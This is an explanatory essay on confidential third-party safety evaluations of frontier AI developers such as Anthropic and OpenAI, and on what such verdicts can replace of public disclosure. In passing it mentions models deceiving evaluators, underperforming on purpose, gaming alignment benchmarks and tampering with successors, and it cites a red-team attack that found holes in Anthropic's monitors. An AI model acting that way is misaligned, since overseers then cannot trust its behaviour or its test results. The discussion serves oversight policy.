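# Confidential safety evaluation by trusted third parties as a substitute for public disclosure

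## What is a confidential third-party evaluation, and whom is it meant to reassure?

In a confidential third-party evaluation, outsiders examine material that a company does not publish and report their conclusions to others. A familiar example is financial auditing, in which accountants examine a firm's private records and investors, who never see those records, read the accountants' opinion. Since 2025, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have tried something similar for safety. They show an outside body how their models behave, how they monitor them and how fast their research is moving, and the outside body reports on the risk.

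The *developer* is the company whose AI systems or safety practices are being examined. The *evaluator* is the outside person or body that examines them and reaches its own conclusions. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on those conclusions without seeing all the evidence, such as a government or an insurer. *Private evidence* is the facts that the evaluator saw but may not publish. A *private-evidence verdict* is a published conclusion that rests on facts the publication does not state. The evaluator usually works under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer often keeps some power over the final text, though the terms vary by contract.

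In August 2026, for example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own systems. It gave a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In November METR published its conclusions in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both conclusions are public, but nobody outside the two organizations can check them against all the data.

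A relying party hopes such a verdict will provide *assurance*, meaning justified confidence in a claim that the party did not check itself. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), the degree of assurance depends on whether the developer controls which systems the evaluator may examine, which questions it may ask, and how much of the result is disclosed.

### What stays private, and why

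For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The companies also supplied unpublished information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal so far for how such work should run, proposes a fuller audit that would also cover training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

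Developers give two main reasons for withholding safety information. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

The security reason is easier to accept, because a list of unrepaired holes in a company's monitoring system would show attackers how to get past it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold the details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and expect them to withhold more as criminals and states use the same systems.

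Trade secrets are more awkward, because the same fact, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research, can be valuable to a competitor and central to the safety question. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A safety advocate might share that reason, and any company guarding its lead would also give it.

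Other evidence is private because there is no public product to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo, itself an evaluator, gives the example of a misaligned model that tampers with its successor. Brundage and colleagues add that testing even a released model may reveal less over time, since its outputs may come from several interacting models, may be deceptive, or may reflect deliberate underperformance.

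Sharing secrets with an evaluator also gives attackers a second place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers took one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers systematically probed its internet-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

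### Who relies on the verdict

The people on the receiving end do not all have the same question.

Governments want to know what dangers are coming and whether they have to act. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute, Britain's government evaluator, expected repeated testing to let governments track capabilities and safeguards over time. It also thought that state evaluators could bring in national security knowledge that private ones lack. Legislators need something more basic, which is reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. METR's president argued for giving them these facts in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Governments also buy AI, and when they do, they have the same questions as any other customer.

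A rival developer wants to know whether a competitor is keeping its word. This matters most for "pacing commitments", which are promises to slow development if others do the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company admit a team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". A company deciding whether to hold back a training run needs something close to a yes or no, while it is still current, on whether the other side is keeping its commitment. That answer would not help it copy the other side's safety methods.

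To write a policy, insurers need standardized, quantifiable data on how likely a loss is and how large it might be. They cannot set a premium from a finding that "risk is low." Brundage and colleagues describe the risks of frontier AI as novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterized, and report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether.

Business customers want to know whether the safeguards described in the sales material exist. They also worry about liability, because the legal standard of care for deploying AI is unsettled. A company that adopts a system may later be sued for negligence, and an independent assessment on file is evidence that it took reasonable care. Investors have similar concerns, though they are less directly exposed.

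Employees are unusual relying parties because they already hold part of the evidence. Someone who works on one model's safeguards may know little about how management decided to release another, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Employees can learn from an outside verdict whether the rest of the company matches what they hear in meetings. They can also check the verdict against their own knowledge, which hardly anyone else can do.

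The public asks the broadest question, whether the risk is acceptable, and is the least able to follow it up. METR lists the public first among the audiences it publishes for, ahead of governments and companies.

An evaluation can have value even if no outside party relies on it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists extra expertise as a benefit, alongside confidence in safety claims. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. Those fixes made users safer whether or not they had heard of the tests.

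### Making facts and weighing them

In a 2026 essay, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, distinguishes between many of the activities called third-party risk assessment. The distinction that comes up most, he writes, is between generating facts and analyzing evidence. An evaluator generates a fact when it runs a test or attacks a system and reports what happened. It analyzes evidence when it takes facts, most of them from the company, and works out what they imply about risk. He thinks the two require different skills and sees little reason for the same organization to do both. For example, the people who try to break into a company's network need not work for the organization that judges its overall safety. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts in the period of greatest danger. If he is right, evaluators will then mostly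 judge what developers have told them.

His other main distinction concerns what the audience sees. He uses "evidence-laundering" for turning private evidence into conclusions that an evaluator can share, though he means nothing negative by it and expects to find a better word. His test is whether the conclusion relied on facts that the report does not state. Suppose an evaluator plants attacks and reports that a monitoring system missed a third of them. Readers cannot check the figure, but they only have to believe that the evaluator is not lying. If it instead reports that, based on private facts, the monitoring looks adequate, readers must also trust its judgment. Cotra (2026) makes the same distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and favors the alternative of *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers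 can form their own view.

The withheld facts may belong to the developer or to the evaluator, and Shlegeris gives each its own column in a table of real projects. Four of his entries:

| Project | Type of work | Relies on the developer's unstated facts? | Relies on the evaluator's unstated facts? | Comparison between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Generates facts | No | Yes | Easy |
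| David Rein's attack on Anthropic's monitors | Generates facts | Yes | No | Hard |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Analyzes evidence | Yes | No | Hard |
| METR's joint assessment of four developers | Both | Slightly | No | Very hard, deliberately |

All four projects concern present risk. Shlegeris separates this from preparedness, or whether a developer is on track to handle later dangers, which requires the assessor to take much more contentious positions about the future. He also distinguishes evaluators who produce an assessment from those who review one the developer wrote. Only the sabotage review was a review of a developer's own assessment.

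Evaluators withhold information of their own only when they are producing new information, presumably because a test soon stops measuring anything once its questions are public. In the monitor attack, a three-week exercise, a METR staff member found several novel vulnerabilities, according to METR, and the sensitive information was Anthropic's. The joint assessment withheld only which company a finding came from.

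That last choice reflects a trade-off. Rankings press companies to behave better, but they also make it more damaging for a company to hand over unflattering information. Shlegeris concludes that an evaluator who depends on private evidence and mainly wants to inform people about the overall level of risk should probably avoid making companies easy to compare.

He describes a related problem with scoring developers that withhold information. If an evaluator fills the gaps with its best guess, a company that is doing worse than expected benefits from hiding it. Marking developers down for withholding information removes that benefit, but then outsiders can't read the score as an estimate of how well the company is doing. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard compiled from public information, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind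 found the scorecard less credible as a result.

The same scheme fits later work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) analyzed evidence as reviewers, and their only source was Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, but its conclusion is still a private-evidence verdict to the extent that it depends on passages missing from the published report.

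### What counts as an audit

A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* complains that people in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues tried to standardize the terms. In their usage, verification confirms that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyzes the properties of systems and of the organizations that run them. Assessment covers either or both. They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" means no more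 than a year behind the best systems. The proposal covers the whole company, including models it never releases, and grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the field directly but also have a professional interest in its growth.

The definition assumes claims precise enough to verify and standards to evaluate them against, but both are scarce. In 2024, the AI Security Institute judged that the science was not mature enough for an evaluation to certify that a system was safe. Two years later, Cotra found the companies' claims about loss of control too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute. Shlegeris makes a different complaint, that *Frontier AI Auditing* and several other widely cited papers conflate generating facts with analyzing evidence. "Evaluation" is the safer term for most of the work done so far.

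Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, test early versions of the model. METR could not test the final version or train the model further. Many people took this for an audit, but METR said in 2024 that it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Claude and was not providing meaningful oversight. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found and no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The companies had shared private evidence with METR, but outsiders had no verdict from METR to rely on.

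Its role then changed quickly. METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report in October 2025. The next month, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would regularly assess whole companies and combine these assessments into public assessments of the industry. The four-company exercise followed in early 2026. That September, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of staff. It brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,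 objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Whether any of this amounts to oversight is still in dispute. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

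## Which purposes of public disclosure can a private evaluation serve?

When a developer publishes evidence about a model's safety, a customer may decide against buying the model, and a researcher at another company may copy a good way of monitoring it. A private-evidence verdict could affect the customer in much the same way, but it would teach the researcher almost nothing. Publication serves at least seven purposes, and a verdict can take over some of them more easily than others:

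| Purpose of publication | Can a private-evidence verdict serve it? | What else would have to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Informing decisions | Mostly, if it answers the reader's own question | Scope, date and the assumptions behind the verdict |
| Deterring bad conduct | Partly, if bad findings reach someone who can act on them | Adverse findings, with the company's name |
| Letting outsiders find errors | Hardly, since only the evaluator can look for them | The evidence and the reasoning |
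| Spreading safety methods | No | Enough technical detail to copy the method |
| Supporting common standards | Partly | Current practices and how well they work |
| Giving citizens a basis for consent | Partly | The size of the risk and who decided it was acceptable |
| Letting people judge the evaluator | No | Methods, access, funding and a good sample of the evidence |

### The case for confidentiality

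Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot show outsiders whether a developer's safety claims are accurate, because some details are too dangerous or too valuable to publish and many need an expert to interpret them. They also criticize current disclosures, which rarely include the exact conditions of a test or enough information to tell whether the result would hold elsewhere, and which don't let readers see whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. Longer reports could supply the missing information about tests, but readers still could not see what the reports omit, whereas someone with access to the internal records could.

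Proponents of confidential evaluation note, as precedent, that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential acquirers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems at its request. Of these, only auditors and laboratories regularly give their verdicts to outsiders, and both usually work to published standards. An acquirer inspects a business for its own benefit, and a penetration tester normally reports to the client.

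In its October 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not share everything relevant to them. It would therefore give evaluators deep access, aiming for them to understand its systems as well as it does. The evaluators would then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, so even under Anthropic's proposal the public would receive evidence as well as conclusions.

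A company may also show a confidential evaluator things it would never publish. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behavior. The timing of an evaluation also matters. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

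A private evaluation should be compared with whatever the company would otherwise have published, which may be very little. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, complained that companies were becoming less transparent even as they warned that their models might soon help non-experts make biological weapons. But a legislature can change how much companies publish, so this argument is more persuasive as advice to an evaluator who has just been offered access than to someone drafting a disclosure law.

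### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made her argument in September 2026, after a wave of incidents involving misaligned AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and people in the industry were discussing how outsiders might verify pacing commitments or audit compliance with safety policies. Cotra thinks both are valuable, but she worries that the discussion takes things in the wrong order.

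An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise and there is a reliable way to test it. Cotra thinks neither condition is met for loss of control, the danger that humans become unable to direct or stop AI systems. She calls the science "nascent", and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but a model may score well only because it learned in training to game the test. The risk is hard to limit to a known range even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve AI research might suddenly produce far more capable successors. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

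She therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much as possible of what they find.

Cotra expects three benefits, one of which is common knowledge between companies. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. She often talks to company researchers who read rivals' papers and risk reports to see how those rivals handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports seldom contain enough detail to help much.

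Publication also brings scientists from outside the companies into debates about standards. They now know too little to take much part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from speed than company employees do, and Cotra expects that standards written with their help would trade safety against speed very differently. Finally, if an evaluator has to explain its evidence and methods publicly, other scientists can tell whether it did a good job, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

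Her premise about immature science is truer of some claims than of others. An evaluator with enough access needs no theory of AI risk to determine whether a company paused a training run. Deciding whether the remaining risk is low takes judgment, and informed people disagree. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on additional non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim might still have been true. A reader with only Anthropic's conclusion, or only METR's, could not have seen what the two disagreed about.

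### How far a verdict goes

A hospital choosing an AI system mainly wants to know whether the system is safe enough for its intended use. It can learn this from a sound verdict, and the underlying evidence might not help it much more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August 2026 edition as 186 pages, nearly all of it new material. Few customers will read that much. Most people depend on an expert whether or not the evidence is public, but public evidence lets them choose their expert, or listen to two who disagree, instead of having to rely on the evaluator the developer gave access to.

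Verdicts also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. An evaluator can usually publish the assumptions without revealing anything sensitive.

Deterrence depends on how likely bad conduct is to be discovered and on what happens next. Inside access makes discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They also suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who reads the full report and has the power to act on it could deter a company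 even if the public saw only a summary. Without such a regulator, deterrence depends on publicity that names the company. METR avoided comparing the companies in its four-company assessment, so customers could not use it to punish the worst of them.

Private readers do find errors. METR published two versions of its review of the February report, one of the text as originally received and one that anticipated changes. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report accordingly and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026). Outside criticism based partly on private material was therefore set to improve the public report. But this process has no second reviewer to check METR's work, and few people are in a position to notice if an evaluator misreads a private document.

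Private evaluators and public readers also catch different mistakes. Mowshowitz found a good deal in the August report alarming but was still moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." He cannot test that presumption from outside, but an evaluator with the internal version can test at least part of it. Hundreds of outside readers can look for weak reasoning in the public pages.

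A verdict does almost nothing to spread safety methods, because a rival who learns that a company's monitoring is adequate has not learned how to build it. An evaluator who works at several companies could in principle carry good practice from one to the next, as consultants do. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such rules would protect trade secrets, but they would also close the most obvious private route for sharing safety methods. Cotra reports that people have tried private sharing programs between companies and found them very difficult in practice.

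Brundage and colleagues say that auditing requires meaningful safety standards. Cotra says that nobody can write good ones until people share an understanding of what companies do now and how well it works. If auditors keep that information private, they withhold what is needed to write the standards they need. An evaluator who has seen several companies could draft standards from private experience, and some might be good. But outside scientists would have trouble improving the draft, and a company that disliked a rule could dismiss it as one evaluator's opinion.

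Consent is harder to define, because no citizen individually agrees to the development of advanced AI. Patients consent to medical treatment without reading the trial data, so private evidence does not in itself rule out consent. But patients are told roughly how large the risk is and can refuse treatment. A citizen who is told only that the risk is "low" does not learn its approximate size and cannot refuse it. Calling the risk low also involves deciding how much danger is tolerable and for whose benefit, which expertise in AI cannot settle. A verdict that gave an estimated range for the risk and named the people who judged it acceptable would at least let voters and their representatives object.

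Readers can learn some things about an evaluator without seeing its evidence. METR, for example, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, says it is funded by donations, and discloses that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. These facts help readers guess whether METR has a motive to be lenient, but readers cannot judge the quality of its analysis unless some of that analysis is public.

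### Which benefits survive redaction

Cotra accepts that complete transparency is unachievable, because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on protecting their intellectual property. She gives the example of METR's Hugging Face investigation, whose published report included an appendix on methodology but left out the investigators' prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as hers. If so, an evaluator can withhold a fair amount and still let readers judge the findings for themselves.

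Redaction should do the least damage to readers' ability to judge the evaluator. They can learn how carefully an evaluator handles ambiguous results from a few worked examples, provided that the company has not chosen which examples stay in. Outside scientists need more than this to check a conclusion. They may be able to do without twenty pages of detail, but if the main reason for the conclusion is deleted, even if it is a single number, they have to take the evaluator's word for it.

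Common knowledge between companies is the easiest of the three to lose, because it consists of information that competitors can use. A company that redacts a report to protect its lead will remove much the same details that a rival would need to copy its work. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's November 2026 assessment. Companies can partly avoid the problem by separating safety methods from facts about capabilities. For example, a company can explain how it checks its models for deception without revealing how much computing power it has. This will not work when the trade secret is itself evidence about risk, as the pace of research is. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

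### Would a duty to publish make companies write less?

A company that had to publish every internal risk assessment might write fewer of them, or have lawyers write them. If so, a disclosure law would keep some of the evidence it was meant to expose from being recorded, and a confidential evaluator might see more than the public would under that law.

Anthropic's August 2026 report gives some support to this worry. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading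 indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic evidently shared doubts with METR that it left out of the public text. Without a private version, it might never have written them down. Confidentiality may have encouraged this candor, but the public learned of the difference, and benefited from the candor, only because METR could read the private version and was free to reveal part of it.

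The same report is also evidence against the worry. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports but changed his mind because this one contained a lot of alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. Publication evidently does not lead every company to write only bland reassurance. However, Anthropic chose to publish, and a company legally required to do so might be more guarded.

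Much probably depends on what a law would require. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns that transparency about safety cases alone would have bad effects on what people believe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. Redwood prefers risk reports, which compile the evidence about current and near-future risk at a company. The choice would plausibly affect what gets written, because someone arguing for safety has more reason to leave out whatever doesn't fit than someone compiling evidence does.

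A law could also treat keeping records and publishing them as separate duties. It could require a company to preserve its internal assessments, show them to an evaluator, and publish a risk report for the evaluator to compare with them. Staff could write frankly in the internal documents, and the company would know that the evaluator would notice if the public report was more optimistic.

### Secret evidence and secret methods

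Private evaluation can keep its rules and participants secret, as well as its evidence. On August 4, 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for the voluntary testing of frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria the testers used, or which "trusted partners" could get early access to the models. The government also would not publish the results or the reasoning behind them.

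In Cato's view, the purpose of evaluation is to build trust by having someone other than the company judge whether its safety claims are sound. It argues that if nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they are looking for, scholars cannot check their assumptions or competence, and people who worry about AI get no real assurance. Cato also fears that a nominally voluntary scheme could become as prescriptive as licensing. It asks whether a company that received government approval despite making a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage. It would rather have Congress write the rules.

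Cato agrees that the government should not release information that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it wants specific restrictions for such details. It sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a "covered model".

Cotra objects that readers cannot see the evidence for a conclusion, whereas Cato objects that they cannot tell what the conclusion means. Suppose an evaluator announces that a model gave no useful help with any of a set of tasks in weapons development, but keeps the tasks and transcripts private. Readers still know what the evaluator tested and what would have counted as failing the test. Another evaluator with the same access could repeat the work, and a legislator could argue that the bar was too low. If the government announces only that a model passed, under criteria it won't disclose, nobody outside can do either. Even later events could hardly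 prove the verdict wrong, since outsiders wouldn't know what it had ruled out.

Exact test questions have to stay secret because they lose their value once developers know them. Schools handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam paper. An evaluator can likewise publish its criteria, the kinds of test it ran and the access it had, while keeping the questions private until it retires them.

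Developers also have an interest in public criteria. Cato expects a secret process to arouse suspicion of cronyism whether the government approves a model or finds it unsafe, and cites the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as an example.

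## When should an outsider believe a verdict whose evidence it cannot see?

An outsider who suspects that an evaluator favors the developer should give its verdict less weight, but rarely none. Once the outsider has put numbers on its suspicions, it can calculate how much less with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The figures in the following example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for any evaluator of AI systems.

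Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a system is unacceptably risky. It expects a sound evaluator, meaning an honest and reasonably competent one, to pass 95% of acceptable systems and also, by mistake, 20% of risky ones. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 are risky and 900 are acceptable. The evaluator passes 20 of the risky systems and 855 of the acceptable ones, so after a pass:

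chance of risk = 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

The outsider may also think the evaluator could be *captured*, meaning that its conclusions serve the company it evaluates. If a captured evaluator passes every system and the chance of capture is 30%, the expected number of risky systems that pass is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44, and the expected number of acceptable ones is 0.7 × 855 + 0.3 × 900 = 868.5. The chance that a system that passed is risky is then 44 / 912.5, or about 4.8%. If the chance of capture is 70%, it rises to 76 / 962.5, or about 7.9%.

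For the general formula, let r be the initial chance of risk and c the chance of capture. A sound evaluator passes a share m of risky systems and a share a of acceptable ones. Then:

chance that a risky system passes: p = c + (1 − c) × m

chance that an acceptable system passes: q = c + (1 − c) × a

chance of risk after a pass = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × q)

| Chance that the evaluator is captured | Chance of risk after a pass | Chance of risk after a fail |
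|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 64% |
| 70% | 7.9% | 64% |
| 100% | 10% | No fail ever occurs |

The same published sentence can therefore reassure one relying party and not another. A government that helped choose the evaluator might put the chance of capture near zero, an insurer at 30% and a rival developer at 70%. If each will go ahead only when it puts the risk below 5%, the government and the insurer will accept a passing verdict and the rival won't, although all three have read it correctly. More favorable findings from the same evaluator would do little to reassure the rival, because a captured evaluator could write those too. The rival needs a reason to think capture is less likely, or an evaluator of its own. It might look at who pays the evaluator, since experiments suggest that who pays auditors affects what they report.

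People also start from different estimates of the risk. Someone who starts at 50% and trusts the evaluator completely still puts the risk at about 17% after a pass, which is higher than the suspicious rival's estimate before the pass. Disagreements about whether a verdict is credible may really be disagreements about how dangerous the technology is, which a more independent evaluator would not settle.

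An evaluator's honesty doesn't help much either if its tests are poor. If an honest evaluator misses 60% of risky systems instead of 20%, a pass lowers the risk only to 6.6%, about the same as a pass from a competent evaluator with a 50% chance of being captured. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged that the science could not yet certify a system as safe, which is a reason to expect a high miss rate even from a fully independent evaluator.

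### Bad news from a friendly evaluator

The last column of the table hardly changes because a captured evaluator never fails any system. A sound evaluator fails 80% of risky systems and 5% of acceptable ones, so a fail is 16 times as likely for a risky system. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to define favorable evidence. In that form, a fail turns initial odds of risk of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. A chance of capture lowers both failure rates in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 16 and a fail is equally strong evidence of risk however likely capture seemed beforehand.

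Real favoritism is usually less complete than this. Suppose a friendly evaluator fails a system only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens for 30% of risky systems and 0.5% of acceptable ones. A pass from this evaluator is weak evidence of safety and leaves the risk at about 7.3%. A fail raises the risk to about 87%, compared with 64% after a fail from the sound evaluator, because the friendly evaluator would have excused a less serious problem.

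A reader who accepts Gyges's charge that METR is too close to Anthropic should therefore discount METR's agreement that the risk was low, but the charge gives no reason to discount METR's conclusion that Anthropic's February report failed to support its own claim about risk. If anything, that conclusion is more convincing coming from an evaluator close to Anthropic. This reasoning applies only to serious findings that the developer would have wanted to avoid, because a captured evaluator might include minor criticism to look independent.

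If outsiders think there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is hostile and fails everything, a fail should raise their estimate of the risk only to about 22%, while a pass should reassure them as much as one from an evaluator without that bias.

Outsiders can learn from an evaluator's record. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is captured, and then sees it pass ten unrelated systems in a row, should raise that estimate to about 62%, because a sound evaluator would pass all ten only about a quarter of the time. This calculation assumes that developers submit systems regardless of how likely they are to pass. If developers repair or withdraw bad systems after a private warning, an honest evaluator may also publish only passes, and outsiders who never hear of the warnings will trust it less than they should.

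### What silence tells an outsider

Sometimes the developer has published nothing, so there is no verdict to interpret. A well-known result in economics, called *unravelling*, covers this case. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may label it vaguely, but may not lie. A box labelled "at least six" must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so every seller with any apples does best by disclosing the exact number.

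Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom says this requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman has withheld something.

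Under those conditions, a developer would gain nothing from a publication veto, the power to block an evaluator's report. If everyone knows that a sound evaluator has finished its work and that the developer can suppress the report, outsiders will take silence to mean a fail, because a developer with a pass would publish it. They will then put the risk at 64%, just as if they had read the failing report.

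Now suppose outsiders think half of all systems are evaluated, and they see only that a system has no report. Of 1,000 systems, 500 had no evaluation, and 50 of those are risky. Among the other 500, developers hide failing results for 40 risky systems and 22.5 acceptable ones. That makes 90 risky systems among the 562.5 without a report, or 16%. A developer hiding a failing result now looks far better than it should, while one that never had an evaluation looks somewhat worse than it should. Announcing each evaluation when it begins would make a bad result much harder to hide, and would reveal nothing sensitive.

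### When silence is innocent

Dye described this kind of uncertainty in 1985, and it is one of several reasons that Asseyer and Weksler (2024) review in *Certification Design with Common Values* for unravelling to stop partway. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey that concentrates on healthcare, education and finance, report that it often does not happen in practice. For evidence about AI safety, most of the conditions it needs are doubtful:

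- Disclosure has to be cheap, but security risks and trade secrets make much of this evidence costly to publish.
- Outsiders have to know that the evidence exists. They can notice that a company has not published a standard test score, but not that it has kept back an internal experiment they have never heard of.
- The developer has to know how good its own product is. The apple seller can count apples, whereas a developer may not know whether its model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested.
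- The claim has to be precise enough for somebody to check. Grossman's example of one that isn't is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A statement that the risk of losing control of a model is low has much the same defect.
- Audiences have to agree on what counts as good news. Very fast AI-assisted research may please investors and alarm a regulator, so a company that says nothing about its pace could be hiding either from one or from the other.

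When disclosure has even a moderate downside, many companies can stay silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a company that discloses its quality loses the equivalent of 20 points. Every company below 40 then stays silent, and outsiders, who know this, value the silent ones at their average of 20. A company at 39 stays silent even though it looks the same as one at 0, because disclosing would raise its valuation by only 19 points and lose it 20.

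Legitimate security reasons for withholding evidence make the problem worse, because a developer that has searched hard for weaknesses in its safeguards has more dangerous material to withhold than one that hardly looked. An outsider who applied Milgrom's extreme skepticism would therefore penalize the search, perhaps hurting the most careful companies most. But if the outsider excuses any silence that a company attributes to security, a careless company can give the same excuse. An evaluator who has read the withheld material can tell outsiders whether security is the real reason, if they trust the evaluator.

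A reader can also be given more information than they can take in. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman presents the most favorable pieces. A rational buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece shown. A developer in effect makes this selection when it summarizes a long risk report. A trusted evaluator could choose what goes in the summary instead.

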